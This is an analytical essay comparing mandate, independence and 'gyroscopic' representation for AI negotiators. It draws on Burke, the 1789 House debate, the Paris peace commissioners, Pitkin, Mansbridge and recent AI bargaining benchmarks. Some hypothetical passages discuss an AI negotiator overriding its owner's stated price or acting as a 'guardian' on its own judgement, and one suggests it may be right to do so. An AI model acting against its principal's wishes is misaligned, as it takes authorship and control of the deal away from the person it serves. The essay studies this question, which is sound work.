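# Mandate, independence and gyroscopic representation for AI negotiators

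## The question and the terms it needs

An AI negotiator is an AI system that exchanges offers with another party and can settle terms for the person or organisation it acts for. Such systems already trade real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes a week in which its models haggled over its employees' belongings. Anyone who uses an AI negotiator has to decide how to keep it working for them. They can give it tight instructions, allow it more discretion but review what it does, or choose a system whose values and judgement they trust and leave it to negotiate.

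Political theorists have long argued over the same choice for human representatives, in what is called the mandate-independence controversy. A mandate is a set of binding instructions, and independence is the freedom to depart from what the represented want. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and not only his labour. *The Mandate vs Independence Controversy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry, still treats the matter as open. Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. She distinguishes promissory representatives, who keep promises; anticipatory representatives, who act on a forecast of what voters will reward at the next election; and gyroscopic representatives, whom voters choose for their settled values and who then act from those values.

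A person who delegates a negotiation may get a good price but have little say in the terms. The choice between these controls therefore depends partly on results and partly on authorship, the extent to which an agreement's terms result from the principal's own decisions.

### How an AI negotiator is set up

An AI negotiator is built on a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to text. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and other economists on markets with AI agents, distinguishes providers that build their own models from providers that adapt someone else's to a particular use. Either way, the user gets a model that someone else has trained, with whatever bargaining habits it learned in training.

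The system prompt is the set of standing written instructions that the model receives before it acts. The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI negotiators, is a typical example. It gives the buyer a private reservation price, which is the most it may pay, and allows three moves (offer, accept, reject). Each reply must contain the decision, a price, a message to the seller, and an estimate of the seller's own limit, which goes only to the researchers. The buyer may not offer less than it did before, accept a price above its reservation price, or reveal private information in its message. In each round the model also receives an update on the state of the bidding.

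Besides rules, the negotiator needs to know what its principal wants. In the car-buying task of Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a deal has ten terms, among them price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side has a private utility function, a rule that gives any complete contract *x* a score:

U(x) = θ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) describes the contract as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and θ lists the weight the party gives each one. A weight is negative when a higher number is worse for the party, as with price for the buyer. If *d* is the score at which the party would walk away, the rescaled score (U(x) − d) / (U<sub>max</sub> − d) runs from 0 at the walk-away point to 1 for the party's ideal contract. Few real principals could write down θ for a car sale. They write sentences instead, and the model has to infer something like the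 weights from them.

The connections between people and models are easiest to see in the test framework of Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Each side consists of a user and an AI agent, and the two agents bargain over a channel that both can read. A user who takes part also has a private channel to their own agent, which the other agent cannot see. There are three points at which the user comes in:

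- Before the first offer, the user briefs the agent, which may ask follow-up questions.
- On any later turn, the agent may consult the user instead of making or accepting a proposal.
- When the agent accepts a proposal, the user must consent. If the user refuses, the talks go on, and if the turns run out both sides get nothing.

If the user is absent, all their preferences go into the prompt at the start, and the agent's acceptance closes the deal. Even a user who takes part never sees the agents' conversation. They learn of the other side's offers only from their own agent's reports, which matters a good deal for authorship.

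### When a principal can exercise control

These controls act at different times, and each depends on the principal knowing something different.

| Time | What the principal does | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Picks a system for its values and judgement | Knowing beforehand how the system tends to act |
| Before the talks | Writes limits, priorities and tactics into the prompt | Foreseeing what will come up |
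| During the talks | Answers questions, sends new instructions | Hearing about the right questions in time |
| After the talks, before the deal binds | Consents or refuses | An honest account of the deal and of the alternatives |
| After the deal binds | Keeps the system, complains or switches to another | Finding out how well the negotiator did |

The law has long treated the principal's control during negotiations as part of what it means to act for someone. In *Defining agency and its scope*, the legal scholar DeMott (2015) writes that a principal keeps the power to send interim instructions, and that the agent must interpret them as the principal would wish at the time the agent acts. Consent at the end is a cruder form of control, because it lets the principal reject a bad deal but not find a better one, and by then the terms usually come as a bundle.

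Political scientists use the names selection and sanction for the first and last rows of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that Mansbridge's sanction model assumes the representative and the represented want different things, so the represented must monitor, reward and punish. Her selection model works only when the candidate already has their own reasons to do what the principal wants, so the effort goes into choosing well. She thinks real arrangements always mix the two. Sanction is harder to apply to AI. A dissatisfied user can drop a provider, and the provider may care, but that prospect may not change what the model does during a negotiation.

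### The basic terms, in one sale

Suppose that the owner of a used bicycle has an AI negotiator sell it. The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the negotiator acts. (A company whose software haggles with its paper supplier is a principal too.)

Her *reservation value* is the worst outcome she would accept rather than walk away. The Program on Negotiation's *What is Reservation Price?* bases this figure on a negotiator's best alternative to a deal, found by listing the other options, valuing each, and taking the best. If a shop has already offered her $150, and the two sales differ only in price, her reservation value is $150.

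Her *mandate* is what she has ordered the negotiator to do or not do, for example "nothing under $170, and cash only". It doesn't have to match her reservation value, and here it is stricter. *Discretion* is the range of terms within which the negotiator may decide without asking her, such as any price from $170 up and any collection day this week.

*Independence*, which is easily confused with discretion, is the freedom to follow one's own judgement where it differs from the principal's wishes. A negotiator can have a lot of discretion without any independence. Suppose the owner has made clear that she wants to hold out for $200, and a buyer offers $180. A negotiator that takes the $180 because it expects no better offer is acting independently. If it picks Tuesday over Wednesday for the collection, it is using discretion, because the choice doesn't conflict with her wishes.

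In political theory, a *delegate* follows the wishes of the people they represent, while a *trustee* follows their own judgement of what is best. The delegate would turn down the $180 or go back to ask, but the trustee would take it and may well be right to do so.

*Authorship* is about where the terms came from. If the owner named $180 and got it, that term is hers. If the negotiator took $20 off in exchange for the buyer's old bicycle trailer, which she had never thought about, she had little part in that term, though she may be glad of the trailer. Agency law shows how someone can be bound by terms she didn't choose. As DeMott describes it, consent in agency law works as an advance expression of the principal's will. It stays in the background while the agent negotiates, and it can bind the principal to a deal within its scope that she no longer wants. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin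 asked more of representation. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she wrote that the represented must be "in some sense acting through" the representative.

### Words that change meaning between fields

"Delegate" is the most likely of these words to mislead. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered people three forms of AI help in a bargaining game. An Advisor suggests a move and the human decides, a Coach comments on a move the human has drafted, and a Delegate makes the move itself without the human's approval. This Delegate has the most freedom of the three, whereas a political delegate is the representative with the least. A reader who assumes the political meaning will therefore take any result about the game's Delegate to mean nearly the opposite of what it does.

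"Agent" has at least four senses. In law, DeMott and Tan (2025) explain, an agent has the power to affect the principal's legal relations, owes the principal loyalty, and remains subject to the principal's right of control. The classic economic definition, by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, requires only that a person perform a service for another and have some decisions to make in doing it; DeMott sets this definition beside the legal one in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. Philosophers call anything an agent if one can ascribe purposes and desires to it. In software, the word means roughly an autonomous system that perceives, reasons and acts towards goals on behalf of a human principal, which is how Shahidi and colleagues use it.

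An economist or a programmer could still call a negotiator an agent if nobody had a right to instruct it, but it would not meet the legal definition, which in any case covers one person acting for another, not a program. Lawyers also make a distinction similar to the one between delegate and trustee. For DeMott, an agent is an extension of the principal, whereas a trustee in the legal sense holds property for someone's benefit and serves as a substitute.

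AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for online purchases by AI shopping agents, uses "mandate" to mean a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay. When the user is present, they review the final basket and approve it. When the user is absent, they approve a set of constraints beforehand, the agent later signs for a specific purchase, and the merchant's software checks the purchase against the constraints. This second arrangement resembles a mandate in the political sense, because the user sets the limits first and the agent decides the rest. But a purchase can satisfy every constraint and still be one the user would have rejected.

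### Why bargaining is hard to instruct

Instructions work well when the person giving them can foresee what will come up. At the start of a negotiation, much of what matters is known only to the other side. The bicycle buyer may be willing to pay $30 extra to have it by Friday, or may own the trailer. The owner could not have written an instruction about either because she didn't know about them.

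Even a fixed list of terms can quickly produce too many combinations to consider one by one. In the car task of Cosentino and colleagues, the choices of model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories allow 810 combinations, not counting price, delivery, down payment or trade-in. Stating preferences and leaving the individual cases to the negotiator helps when the principal's preferences are simple. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly has to weigh price against speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things at once. They note that people can't fully or consistently say what they want, and that the system may misread what they do say. They add that an agent has to learn when to act alone and when to defer to its principal, which is discretion from the agent's side.

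An agent may also bargain over terms that nobody listed. Pan and colleagues' scheme would class it as misconduct for an engineer's agent to offer a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work, because follow-on work is not among the negotiable terms. This rule seems right for a game with fixed payoffs, but a real engineer might be delighted with the same offer. Whether it is a breach or good bargaining depends on how much discretion she meant to give her agent, and she may not have thought about that until the offer appeared.

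The other difficulty is that a party's limits are worth money to its opponent. In the car task the buyer may pay up to $45,000 and the seller may go down to $25,000, which leaves $20,000 to divide if price is all that matters. A seller who learns the buyer's ceiling can ask for $44,900 and wait. So the part of a mandate that most protects the principal is also the part the other side would most like to know. Keeping the limit out of the messages isn't enough, because every proposal, acceptance or refusal reveals something about a party's private valuations, as Zhu and colleagues note of their game. If a negotiator refuses everything under $170 and takes the first offer above it, anyone who deals with it twice can work out its floor. The principal can keep the figure to herself and have the negotiator ask her, but then she has to be available for every close call.

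### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument, from Burke onwards, can establish what each form of control commits a principal to and where two things people want from a representative contradict each other, but not how often the contradiction comes up in practice. Formal models show when a principal benefits from instructing a negotiator and when it is better to choose one with particular preferences, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. The results apply to AI systems only if those assumptions do.

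Experiments are the best evidence on cause and effect in how people and models behave, because they can change one thing, such as the wording of an instruction or the presence of a user, and hold the rest constant. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone would be content with the deal afterwards, because the payoffs are usually invented and sometimes the users are too. A field trial with real goods is better evidence on this, but only for one group of people in one market. Developers' published rules are evidence of what a company intends its models to do for a principal, but finding out whether the models do it requires testing them.

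## Burke, Pitkin and the argument over instructions

The best-known argument against binding instructions comes from Edmund Burke's victory speech at Bristol in the autumn of 1774. Bristol, then Britain's second port, was electing two members of Parliament. Underdown's 1961 pamphlet *Bristol and Burke* puts the electorate at about 5,000, the third largest in the country. After twenty-three days of voting, the merchant Henry Cruger won one seat with 3,565 votes and Burke won the other with 2,707.

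People in Bristol were already arguing about instructions. Cruger was a leader of a radical club, the Independent Society, which had tried to instruct the city's previous members to vote for the reform of Parliament. When that failed, the club adopted Cruger to stand against them. After the poll closed, Cruger told the crowd that electors had a right to instruct their members and that he would feel bound by their directions. Burke disagreed in the next speech, on 3 November.

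### The Bristol speech

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke concedes that a representative should live in "the closest correspondence" with his constituents, give their wishes great weight, attend to their business without pause, and always put their interest before his own. But he may not give up his opinion, judgement or conscience to them. Burke says the representative holds these as a trust from Providence. Since the voters didn't give them to him, they can't take them away.

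Cruger had said that a member's will ought to be subject to that of his constituents. Burke replies that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will would certainly come first. But he thinks government is a matter of reason and judgement, and to judge well a person has to hear the arguments. Binding instructions commit a member to a conclusion that other people reached before the arguments began. Burke asks what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion", where one group deliberates and another, perhaps three hundred miles away, decides.

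Burke separates opinions from mandates. Constituents may always give an opinion, and the member must seriously consider it. He rejects only mandates that the member must obey, vote for and argue for even when they go against his clearest conviction.

Burke's main premise is about timing, so it counts against any instruction that is fixed before the discussion and cannot be revised afterwards. It doesn't count against constituents who hear the arguments before giving their orders. Hardly any voter in Bristol could do that in 1774, but Burke has a separate argument that would apply even to those who could.

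### The congress of ambassadors

Burke says Parliament is a deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, each of whom must maintain his own side's interest "as an Agent and Advocate, against other Agents and Advocates". Once Bristol's voters have chosen a member, he is a member of Parliament rather than the member for Bristol. If Bristol wants something plainly opposed to the good of everyone else, its member should be no more willing than any other to pursue it.

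An AI negotiator selling a bicycle maintains one party's interest against another's, which Burke says is not the role of a member of Parliament. If it followed Burke's rule for members, it might work out that the buyer is short of money and the owner is not, and take $20 off the price for their combined good. That would be disloyal unless the owner had asked for it, though the same concern for everyone's interests would be public spirit in a legislator. Burke doesn't say what ambassadors owe to those who send them, but his contrast with members of Parliament only works if ambassadors owe something different, and the natural reading is that it is appropriate to give them instructions.

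Both sides gain from a deal, and they can often gain more by trading things they value differently, such as the collection day and the bicycle trailer in the earlier example. These shared gains could be seen as a common good. But once the parties have found all such trades, they still have to settle a price, and every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Deliberation won't reveal a correct price that both ought to accept. The owner also wants her part of the shared gains for her own sake, so her negotiator can look for them simply as her agent.

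Burke's argument from conscience is also weaker for negotiators. He thinks it is wrong to make a member argue for something he doesn't believe, but advocates do this as part of their job. A negotiator that privately thinks $180 is a fair price can ask for $200 without wronging anyone, as long as it doesn't lie.

Burke's point about discussion and decision does carry over, because a negotiator learns things during the talks that the owner could not have allowed for, such as the buyer's Friday deadline. But the point is weaker in a market than in Parliament, because Burke's member listens to colleagues who are supposed to want what he wants, while a negotiator listens to someone who profits from misleading it. A buyer who mentions an identical bicycle across town for $160 may be lying. The more freely a negotiator can act on what it hears, the more a buyer can gain by misleading it, so a fixed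 floor of $170 gives some protection.

Distance is also less of an obstacle than in Burke's time, because the negotiator can message its owner. If it reports what it has learned and she decides, the decision follows the discussion and is still hers. Burke's premise therefore favours late instructions over early ones. It favours independence only where asking would take too long, demand too much of the owner's attention, or lose something important in the retelling. Formal models quantify how much extra knowledge makes up for a given difference in aims.

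### Burke's six years as member for Bristol

Burke acted on what he had said. In 1778 he supported proposals to relax the restrictions on Irish trade, although Bristol's merchants thought this would badly damage their own trade. The Society of Merchant Venturers organised petitions and deputations and sent a circular to every city and borough in the kingdom. Some of Burke's closest friends, including a man who had nominated him in 1774, warned him of the effect. He declined to come to Bristol to face his critics and instead, according to Underdown, wrote many letters lecturing them on the moral issues. In 1780 he annoyed them again by backing a bill to soften the law on imprisonment for debt, although this time he tried hard to meet their objections. His support for Catholic relief caused a third quarrel.

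Burke did attend to Bristol's business. Soon after his election he got Parliament to amend a heavy duty on Indian corn at the request of six Bristol merchants, who thanked him publicly. But by the summer of 1780 he had not visited the city for four years, which is hard to reconcile with the close correspondence he had praised. He came back in August, stood again, polled badly on the first day of voting and withdrew. His patron Lord Rockingham found him a safe seat elsewhere.

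Burke's defeat is poor evidence of whether voters preferred independence or obedience to instructions. The editor who introduces Burke's speech comes close to treating it as a verdict on independence, writing that the discontent Burke caused by acting against his constituents' wishes made it obvious that he couldn't win. Underdown gives more weight to organisation, and argues that Burke lost mainly because he never tried to work with Cruger or build a joint campaign with him. In Underdown's account, the war had also made opposition to the government look unpatriotic and had ruined some of Burke's backers, and the quarrels over Ireland, debtors and Catholics only put the result beyond doubt. This explanation fits better with what happened to Cruger, who had promised to obey instructions and lost heavily in the same election, partly because Burke's supporters stayed at home.

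Burke's case is better evidence of how well sanction works. The merchants could threaten his seat in 1780, but that threat hadn't changed his position on Irish trade in 1778. The editor and Underdown are both inclined to think Burke had the stronger argument on the merits. If so, he was right about what was good for Ireland and for the country as a whole. A member of Parliament can defend himself on that ground, but a merchant's hired negotiator could not.

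### The case for instructions

Some members of the first United States Congress took the other side and defended instructions. On 15 August 1789, while the House of Representatives was debating the constitutional amendment that now protects free speech and petition, Thomas Tucker of South Carolina moved to add a right of the people "to instruct their Representatives". According to Teaching American History's *Debates over the Bill of Rights in the First Congress*, he had already pointed out that Virginia and North Carolina had proposed such a right. The speeches that followed are in the University of Chicago Press's *Debate in House of Representatives*.

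John Page of Virginia argued that every freeman would have a right to come and vote on the laws himself if that were practical. Because the country is too large for that, he said, the people let representatives exercise part of their authority. On this view, people who use representatives only because they can't all attend have not given up the right to direct them.

Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts noted that supporters of the Constitution had always declared that sovereignty stays with the people. He thought it absurd to add that the people may not instruct and control those who act for them. He also argued that the framers had built checks into the Constitution because they expected officials to go wrong sometimes, and that instructions would be one more check. Finally, he used the argument about knowledge in favor of instructions, saying that people outside the House know things its members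 do not and that their instructions would supply "a fund of useful information".

This last argument is strong in bargaining. Burke's premise covers only the knowledge that comes out of the discussion, such as what the negotiator learns about the buyer. The principal knows much of what matters before the discussion starts. The owner may know, for example, that she is moving house on the first of the month and would rather have a middling price this week than a good one later.

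The supporters were less clear about how far an instruction should bind. Gerry believed the people had a right to bind their representatives, but he read Tucker's wording as leaving a member free to disobey and the voters free to drop him at the next election. Thomas Sumter of South Carolina wanted members to obey as far as was "consistent and proper". Jeremiah Wadsworth of Connecticut, an opponent, argued that an instruction that leaves the member discretion is no instruction at all. He added that he had known members who disobeyed their instructions and won re-election, while voters despised those who had obeyed against their own judgement.

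Some of the opponents' many objections depend on a legislature having many members and millions of principals. The table sorts the main objections by whether they still apply when one negotiator acts for one person.

| Objection in 1789 | Speaker | With one negotiator and one principal |
|---|---|---|
| One district cannot speak for the whole people | Madison | Does not apply |
| It is hard to find out what a majority wants | Sedgwick | Applies only if the principal is a divided organisation |
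| Members with conflicting orders could pass nothing | Hartley | Applies in part: two rigid mandates can rule out a deal that both principals would like |
| Parties may have to sacrifice their measures "in mutual concessions" | Livermore | Applies |
| Instructions may still be on the road when the vote comes | Smith | Applies if the principal is slow to answer |
| A representative may know facts that his constituents do not | Madison | Applies |

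Gerry's argument from sovereignty is stronger when applied to a negotiator. James Madison could answer that the voters of a single district are only a fragment of the people and may contradict the rest, but that answer doesn't apply to the owner of a bicycle, who is the negotiator's only principal. Thomas Hartley of Pennsylvania, who spoke first against the motion, distinguished representation from agency, "which may require written instructions", and a negotiator's work is agency in this sense. The House voted the motion down, but a person could agree with nearly everything its opponents said about Congress and still want to give a negotiator orders.

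### The American commissioners in Paris

Madison's point about facts is the hardest to answer, and a negotiation that had ended only a few years earlier illustrates it. In June 1781, during the War of Independence, Congress sent instructions to its peace commissioners, who included John Adams, Benjamin Franklin and John Jay. The instructions, in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Commissions and Instructions for Mediation and Peace*, required any treaty to secure American independence and leave the existing treaties with France in force. On everything else, including boundaries, Congress told the commissioners what it hoped for but thought it unsafe to tie them down from so far away. It also told them to undertake nothing without the knowledge and concurrence of the French king's ministers, and "ultimately to govern yourselves by their advice & opinion".

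The commissioners had wide discretion over terms but almost none over how to reach them, and an ally with its own aims had the final say. Congress added the clause about advice after its members had consulted the French minister in Philadelphia. The war was going badly at the time, and the Society's editors think Congress would have accepted peace on almost any terms. By the autumn of 1782, after the British defeat at Yorktown, Britain was offering far more than anyone had expected. The instructions were in cipher, and Adams seems to have deciphered only parts of his copy. He left the passage containing the order to follow French advice undeciphered, and later wrote that he first saw the order when he reached Paris.

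At the end of November 1782 the commissioners signed preliminary articles with Britain without showing them to the French. They also agreed to a secret article on the northern border of West Florida, which would apply if Britain held that territory when the war ended. Adams, Franklin and Jay reported to Philadelphia in December that the articles would go into a final treaty once France and Britain had agreed on terms of their own (*The American Peace Commissioners to Robert R. Livingston*).

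Livingston, the secretary for foreign affairs, praised the terms in his answer of March 1783, *Robert R. Livingston to the American Peace Commissioners*. He wrote that Congress had given them its "warmest approbation" and that the boundaries were as extensive as Americans had a right to expect. But he was pained that the commissioners had signed without telling France and had kept the Florida article secret even afterwards. He thought the secrecy had gained them nothing, because even if the French had disliked the finished terms, they could not have worked against them so late without putting themselves in Britain's power. He also thought it had damaged the country's reputation for candour and for keeping its engagements.

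In their reply of July 1783 (Massachusetts Historical Society, *Papers of John Adams, volume 15*), the commissioners relied on the same premise as Burke's speech. They wrote that Livingston was "necessarily unacquainted" with circumstances known to those on the spot, and that people at a distance could see events only through "the dull Medium of Representation".

Jay had drafted a much fuller defence, which gave the circumstances:

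- The French foreign minister, Vergennes, had resisted all four of the main American demands. He thought it premature to insist on recognition before the talks, the boundary claims extravagant and the claim to the fishery too broad, and he wanted the Americans to reinstate the loyalists.
- The British prime minister, Shelburne, needed a settlement before Parliament met again. His envoy was giving ground quickly, and perhaps beyond what the British cabinet had authorised.
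- If the commissioners had shown Vergennes the articles, he would have asked them to wait until all the powers could sign together. During the delay the British could have taken back their concessions.
- To refuse such a request would have offended France more than signing without its knowledge.

Jay admitted that this was "a Departure from the Line of Conduct prescribed by our Instructions". He excused it by saying that Congress had given the instructions for America's sake, because it supposed that French advice would serve American interests, and that if Congress was wrong about that, it alone had a right to complain. This goes further than DeMott's rule about interpreting instructions as the principal would wish, because Jay was claiming that the reason for the instruction had failed, rather than interpreting it.

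The commissioners may also have wronged France, which is a separate question. The 1778 treaty of alliance, as quoted in EBSCO's *Letters on Peace with Great Britain*, forbade either country to conclude a peace with Britain without the other's formal consent. Jay denied that they had broken it, and his argument had some merit, since the articles were only preliminary and had to wait until France and Britain agreed to peace.

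Congress never ruled on the disobedience. A committee proposed thanking the commissioners, having them disclose the secret article, and recording a wish that they had shown France the treaty before signing. Then a ship brought news of a general peace, and the members let the matter drop. Congress ratified the provisional treaty on 15 April 1783.

This case shows that representatives can break an instruction because of what they learn in the talks and still delight their principal, but not that breaking it improved the terms. Nobody knows what would have happened if the commissioners had told the French, and the claim that secrecy was necessary came from the people who had to justify it. Being at the talks gave all the commissioners more information, but they still disagreed. Franklin thought the French well disposed towards America, objected to Jay's passage, and got it left out of the letter.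 This departure is also famous partly because it went well. To say how often disobedience succeeds, one would also need to count the envoys who ignored their orders and came home with a worse treaty or none.

### Pitkin on why the dispute does not end

Hanna Pitkin devoted a chapter of *The Concept of Representation* (1967) to the mandate-independence controversy and asked why neither side had won after so long. She argues that each side is right about part of what "representation" means, and goes wrong when it treats that part as the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her the definition that to represent is to "make present again". The people represented have to be present in the action, even though someone else carries it out.

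This rules out both extremes. A representative who does whatever he thinks best, regardless of what the represented want, may be governing them well or looking after them kindly, as a guardian looks after a child. But they are no longer present in his actions, so he isn't representing them. At the other extreme, a person who only carries out orders is a tool through which the principals act for themselves, and nobody is acting on their behalf. Software can be at either extreme. A program that raises a bid a dollar at a time up to a fixed limit is a tool. A system that let the bicycle go for $100 because it judged that the owner would be happier with a tidy garage would be acting as a guardian.

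Pitkin expects no general rule for cases between the extremes. The meaning of "representation" sets the outer limits, and a person's position within them depends on their other beliefs. Burke thought interests were objective and that a wise man could discover them by reasoning, so he saw little need to let constituents' wishes decide. Someone who thinks that only the person concerned can say what is in her interest will want the representative to keep consulting constituents. The wiser someone believes the representative is compared with the represented, the less sense it makes to bind him with instructions. The kind of question also matters. Consultation adds little if the question has a right answer that an expert can find, but if it is purely a matter of taste, nobody can answer it for constituents. Pitkin places most political questions between the two.

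A sale can contain both kinds. What used bicycles of a certain age usually fetch is close to a question of fact, and the negotiator may well know more about it than the owner. Whether she would like a trailer is for her to say. Applied in this way, Pitkin's account suggests that a principal should decide term by term how much independence to allow, and needn't pick one policy for the whole negotiation. (The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld later argued that the two-way division between mandate and independence itself hides several distinctions.)

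Pitkin is more definite about disagreement. She holds that a representative must act in the interest of the people he represents and be responsive to them. He must be able to use his own judgement, and they must be capable of judgement too, so that he is not simply taking care of them. They could therefore come into conflict at any time, but normally they shouldn't. When they do, he owes an explanation of why what they want would not be in their interest on this occasion. If he persistently disagrees with them and has no good explanation of that kind, he is no longer representing them.

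This requirement is stricter than it may look. Burke explained his position on Irish trade at length, but mostly by appealing to moral principle and the need for an unprejudiced view. If he represented the merchants of Bristol, he needed to explain it in terms of their interests. Jay's draft met this standard by arguing that obeying instructions would have lost America the concessions Congress wanted. But the commissioners cut that explanation to get Franklin's signature, and their joint letter promised only that Congress would hear the particulars later.

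An explanation is also of little use to a principal who cannot check it. An owner who knows about the talks only from her negotiator's reports has to take its reasons on trust. Congress was somewhat better off, because its commissioners disagreed and wrote home separately. In July 1783 Adams sent Livingston the substance of Jay's charges against the French. Franklin wrote the same month to defend the French court, and added that Adams was an honest man but in some things "absolutely out of his senses".

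## Mansbridge's three models and the dispute with Rehfeld

Burke and his opponents argued about what a representative ought to do. In the late twentieth century, political scientists described in detail how American legislators actually deal with their constituents, and Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, tried to bring the theory into line with these accounts. She starts from the traditional idea that representatives make promises and then keep or break them, which she calls promissory representation. She adds anticipatory, gyroscopic and surrogate representation, the last of which involves legislators representing people outside their own districts. She considers all four legitimate, but the newer forms don't meet the standard of accountability that suits promises, so she gives each its own standard.

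### Promissory representation

A promissory representative makes campaign promises, and voters choose her partly because of them. Voters have power over her through that election, because what they wanted then governs what she does for the rest of the term. She may keep her promises because she thinks people should, or because voters can punish her at the next election if she doesn't. Mansbridge didn't need new research for this model because it was already the usual one.

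The standard is whether the representative kept her promises, and anyone with the campaign speeches and the voting record can check. It applies to one representative and her voters, without reference to the rest of the political system. Its weakness is that it gives no guidance on anything the campaign left out. If a friend promises to sell the owner's bicycle for at least $170, he should refuse an offer of $160, but the promise doesn't settle whether he should accept $160 and a trailer.

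### Anticipatory representation

An anticipatory representative thinks about the next election rather than the last one. The model comes from research on retrospective voting, in which voters judge politicians by how the past few years have gone. If voters do this, a legislator who wants to stay in office has to predict their judgment. Mansbridge also cites *Dynamic Representation* (1995), in which James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson traced how American policy follows changes in public opinion. They distinguished two ways this can happen. Elections can replace the politicians, or sitting politicians can see the change coming and adjust.

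Power over an anticipatory representative therefore belongs to the voters of the next election, who may not have made up their minds yet. They influence her only through her forecast of what they will want, and if the forecast is bad, she may serve wishes that nobody has. She may also be right to break a promise if voters have changed their minds since she made it.

The representative also has a reason to change voters' minds. If she can persuade them by election day that she acted well, she gets the same approval as if she had done what they wanted from the start. She could persuade them by explaining facts they lacked or by misleading them, and the votes would look the same, so approval at the next election is not enough to show that she represented them well. Mansbridge judges representation by the quality of the mutual education between elections, meaning how much voters learn from their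 representative about the issues and how much she learns from them about their lives and wishes.

In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, Mansbridge (2005) describes a case in which this education failed. Several members of Congress voted for national insurance against catastrophic health costs, then reversed their votes after the insurance industry campaigned against it. They told a researcher that with enough time they could have explained to constituents why the bill was good for the nation. But they had only brief television appearances, mailings and meetings, and couldn't compete with the industry's advertising. If they were right about the bill, they served voters badly by voting in the way voters would approve. However, this explanation comes from the legislators themselves and makes them look good.

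### Gyroscopic representation

A gyroscope is a spinning wheel that holds its direction when its mounting turns. A gyroscopic representative acts on her own idea of people's interests, her common sense and her principles, which come partly from her background. Mansbridge writes that in the pure case voters have no power over her, only over the legislature, by electing her to it or removing her. Mansbridge contrasts this with "induced" representation, her name for the promissory and anticipatory models together, in which voters' power leads the representative to do things she otherwise wouldn't. No real representative is purely one or the other. Even a politician with strong convictions will change something about her behaviour to get elected, perhaps without noticing.

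Mansbridge says that several political scientists think the gyroscopic model accurately describes much of the relationship between American voters and their representatives. She names James Fearon; Stimson and his colleagues; John Kingdon, who wrote a book on how congressmen decide their votes; and Robert Bernstein, whose book has "the myth of constituency control" in its subtitle. Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because a legislator who votes as her district would like may be acting from conviction or from fear, and her votes alone don't show which.

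A study that Mansbridge cites in her later work avoids part of this difficulty. In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004), David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler looked at very close elections to the House of Representatives, where chance largely decides who wins. They found that a change in a party's strength in a district didn't then alter how the district's representatives voted in the House. Voters chose between the two candidates' policies but didn't pull either candidate towards the middle. This fits the gyroscopic model well, although a legislator who ignores her voters may be following her party or her donors rather than her own principles.

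The standard for gyroscopic representation is that there should be good deliberation when voters choose a representative, and that it should be fairly easy for them to keep or replace her afterwards. The better their first choice, the less often they will want to replace anyone. Mansbridge doesn't object to a well-chosen representative staying until retirement, but she does object to the advantages of incumbency, which make bad representatives hard to remove, and to term limits, which force out good ones.

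Mansbridge also insists that a gyroscopic representative is not necessarily a trustee. She regards the trustee as the least democratic kind of gyroscopic representative, because the word implies that the representative is wiser than the voters. Voters often want someone "just like" them, and they may choose a representative because they expect her to think as they do. A gyroscopic representative also doesn't have to pursue the good of the whole nation, as Burke thought a member of Parliament should. Voters could choose someone who will always support benefits for one group, and she would be gyroscopic as long as she did so from conviction. This matters for bargaining, where a representative is supposed to take one side.

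### When choosing well is better than monitoring

Mansbridge (2009), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, extends the argument to principals and agents in general, asking when a principal should put effort into selection and when into sanctions. Political scientists had described selection in the early 1960s as one of two ways constituents control representatives, but after the 1970s most focused on sanctions.

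Selection becomes more attractive as the agent's aims become more likely to match the principal's. In a working paper of the same title (2008), Mansbridge adds that selection is efficient when agents face decisions nobody can predict, are hard to monitor, and have to act flexibly. These conditions all make instructions and sanctions less useful. For example, a principal can't fairly reward or punish conduct she hasn't seen, and an agent who fears punishment for any departure from routine will be slow to make one.

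The model requires at least one candidate who is competent and honest, and who already wants roughly what the principal wants for reasons that don't depend on the principal's rewards. The principal must also be able to identify that candidate, which Mansbridge says requires good information about the agent's motives, or about a pattern of past behaviour that reveals them. This is hard, because once people know what kind of agent principals are looking for, everyone who wants the job has a reason to look like one. She thinks the model applies to a "small but significant" set of cases.

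Mansbridge acknowledges that elections do not meet that condition very well, and she calls the electoral system the crucial problem for gyroscopic representation. Campaigns rely on short slogans, candidates avoid answering attacks for fear of drawing attention to them, and cynical voters stop taking in new information. The 2004 American presidential campaign cost $718 million, and in her view citizens were not much better informed afterward. Her case for selection in politics is therefore partly an argument for improving how people choose representatives.

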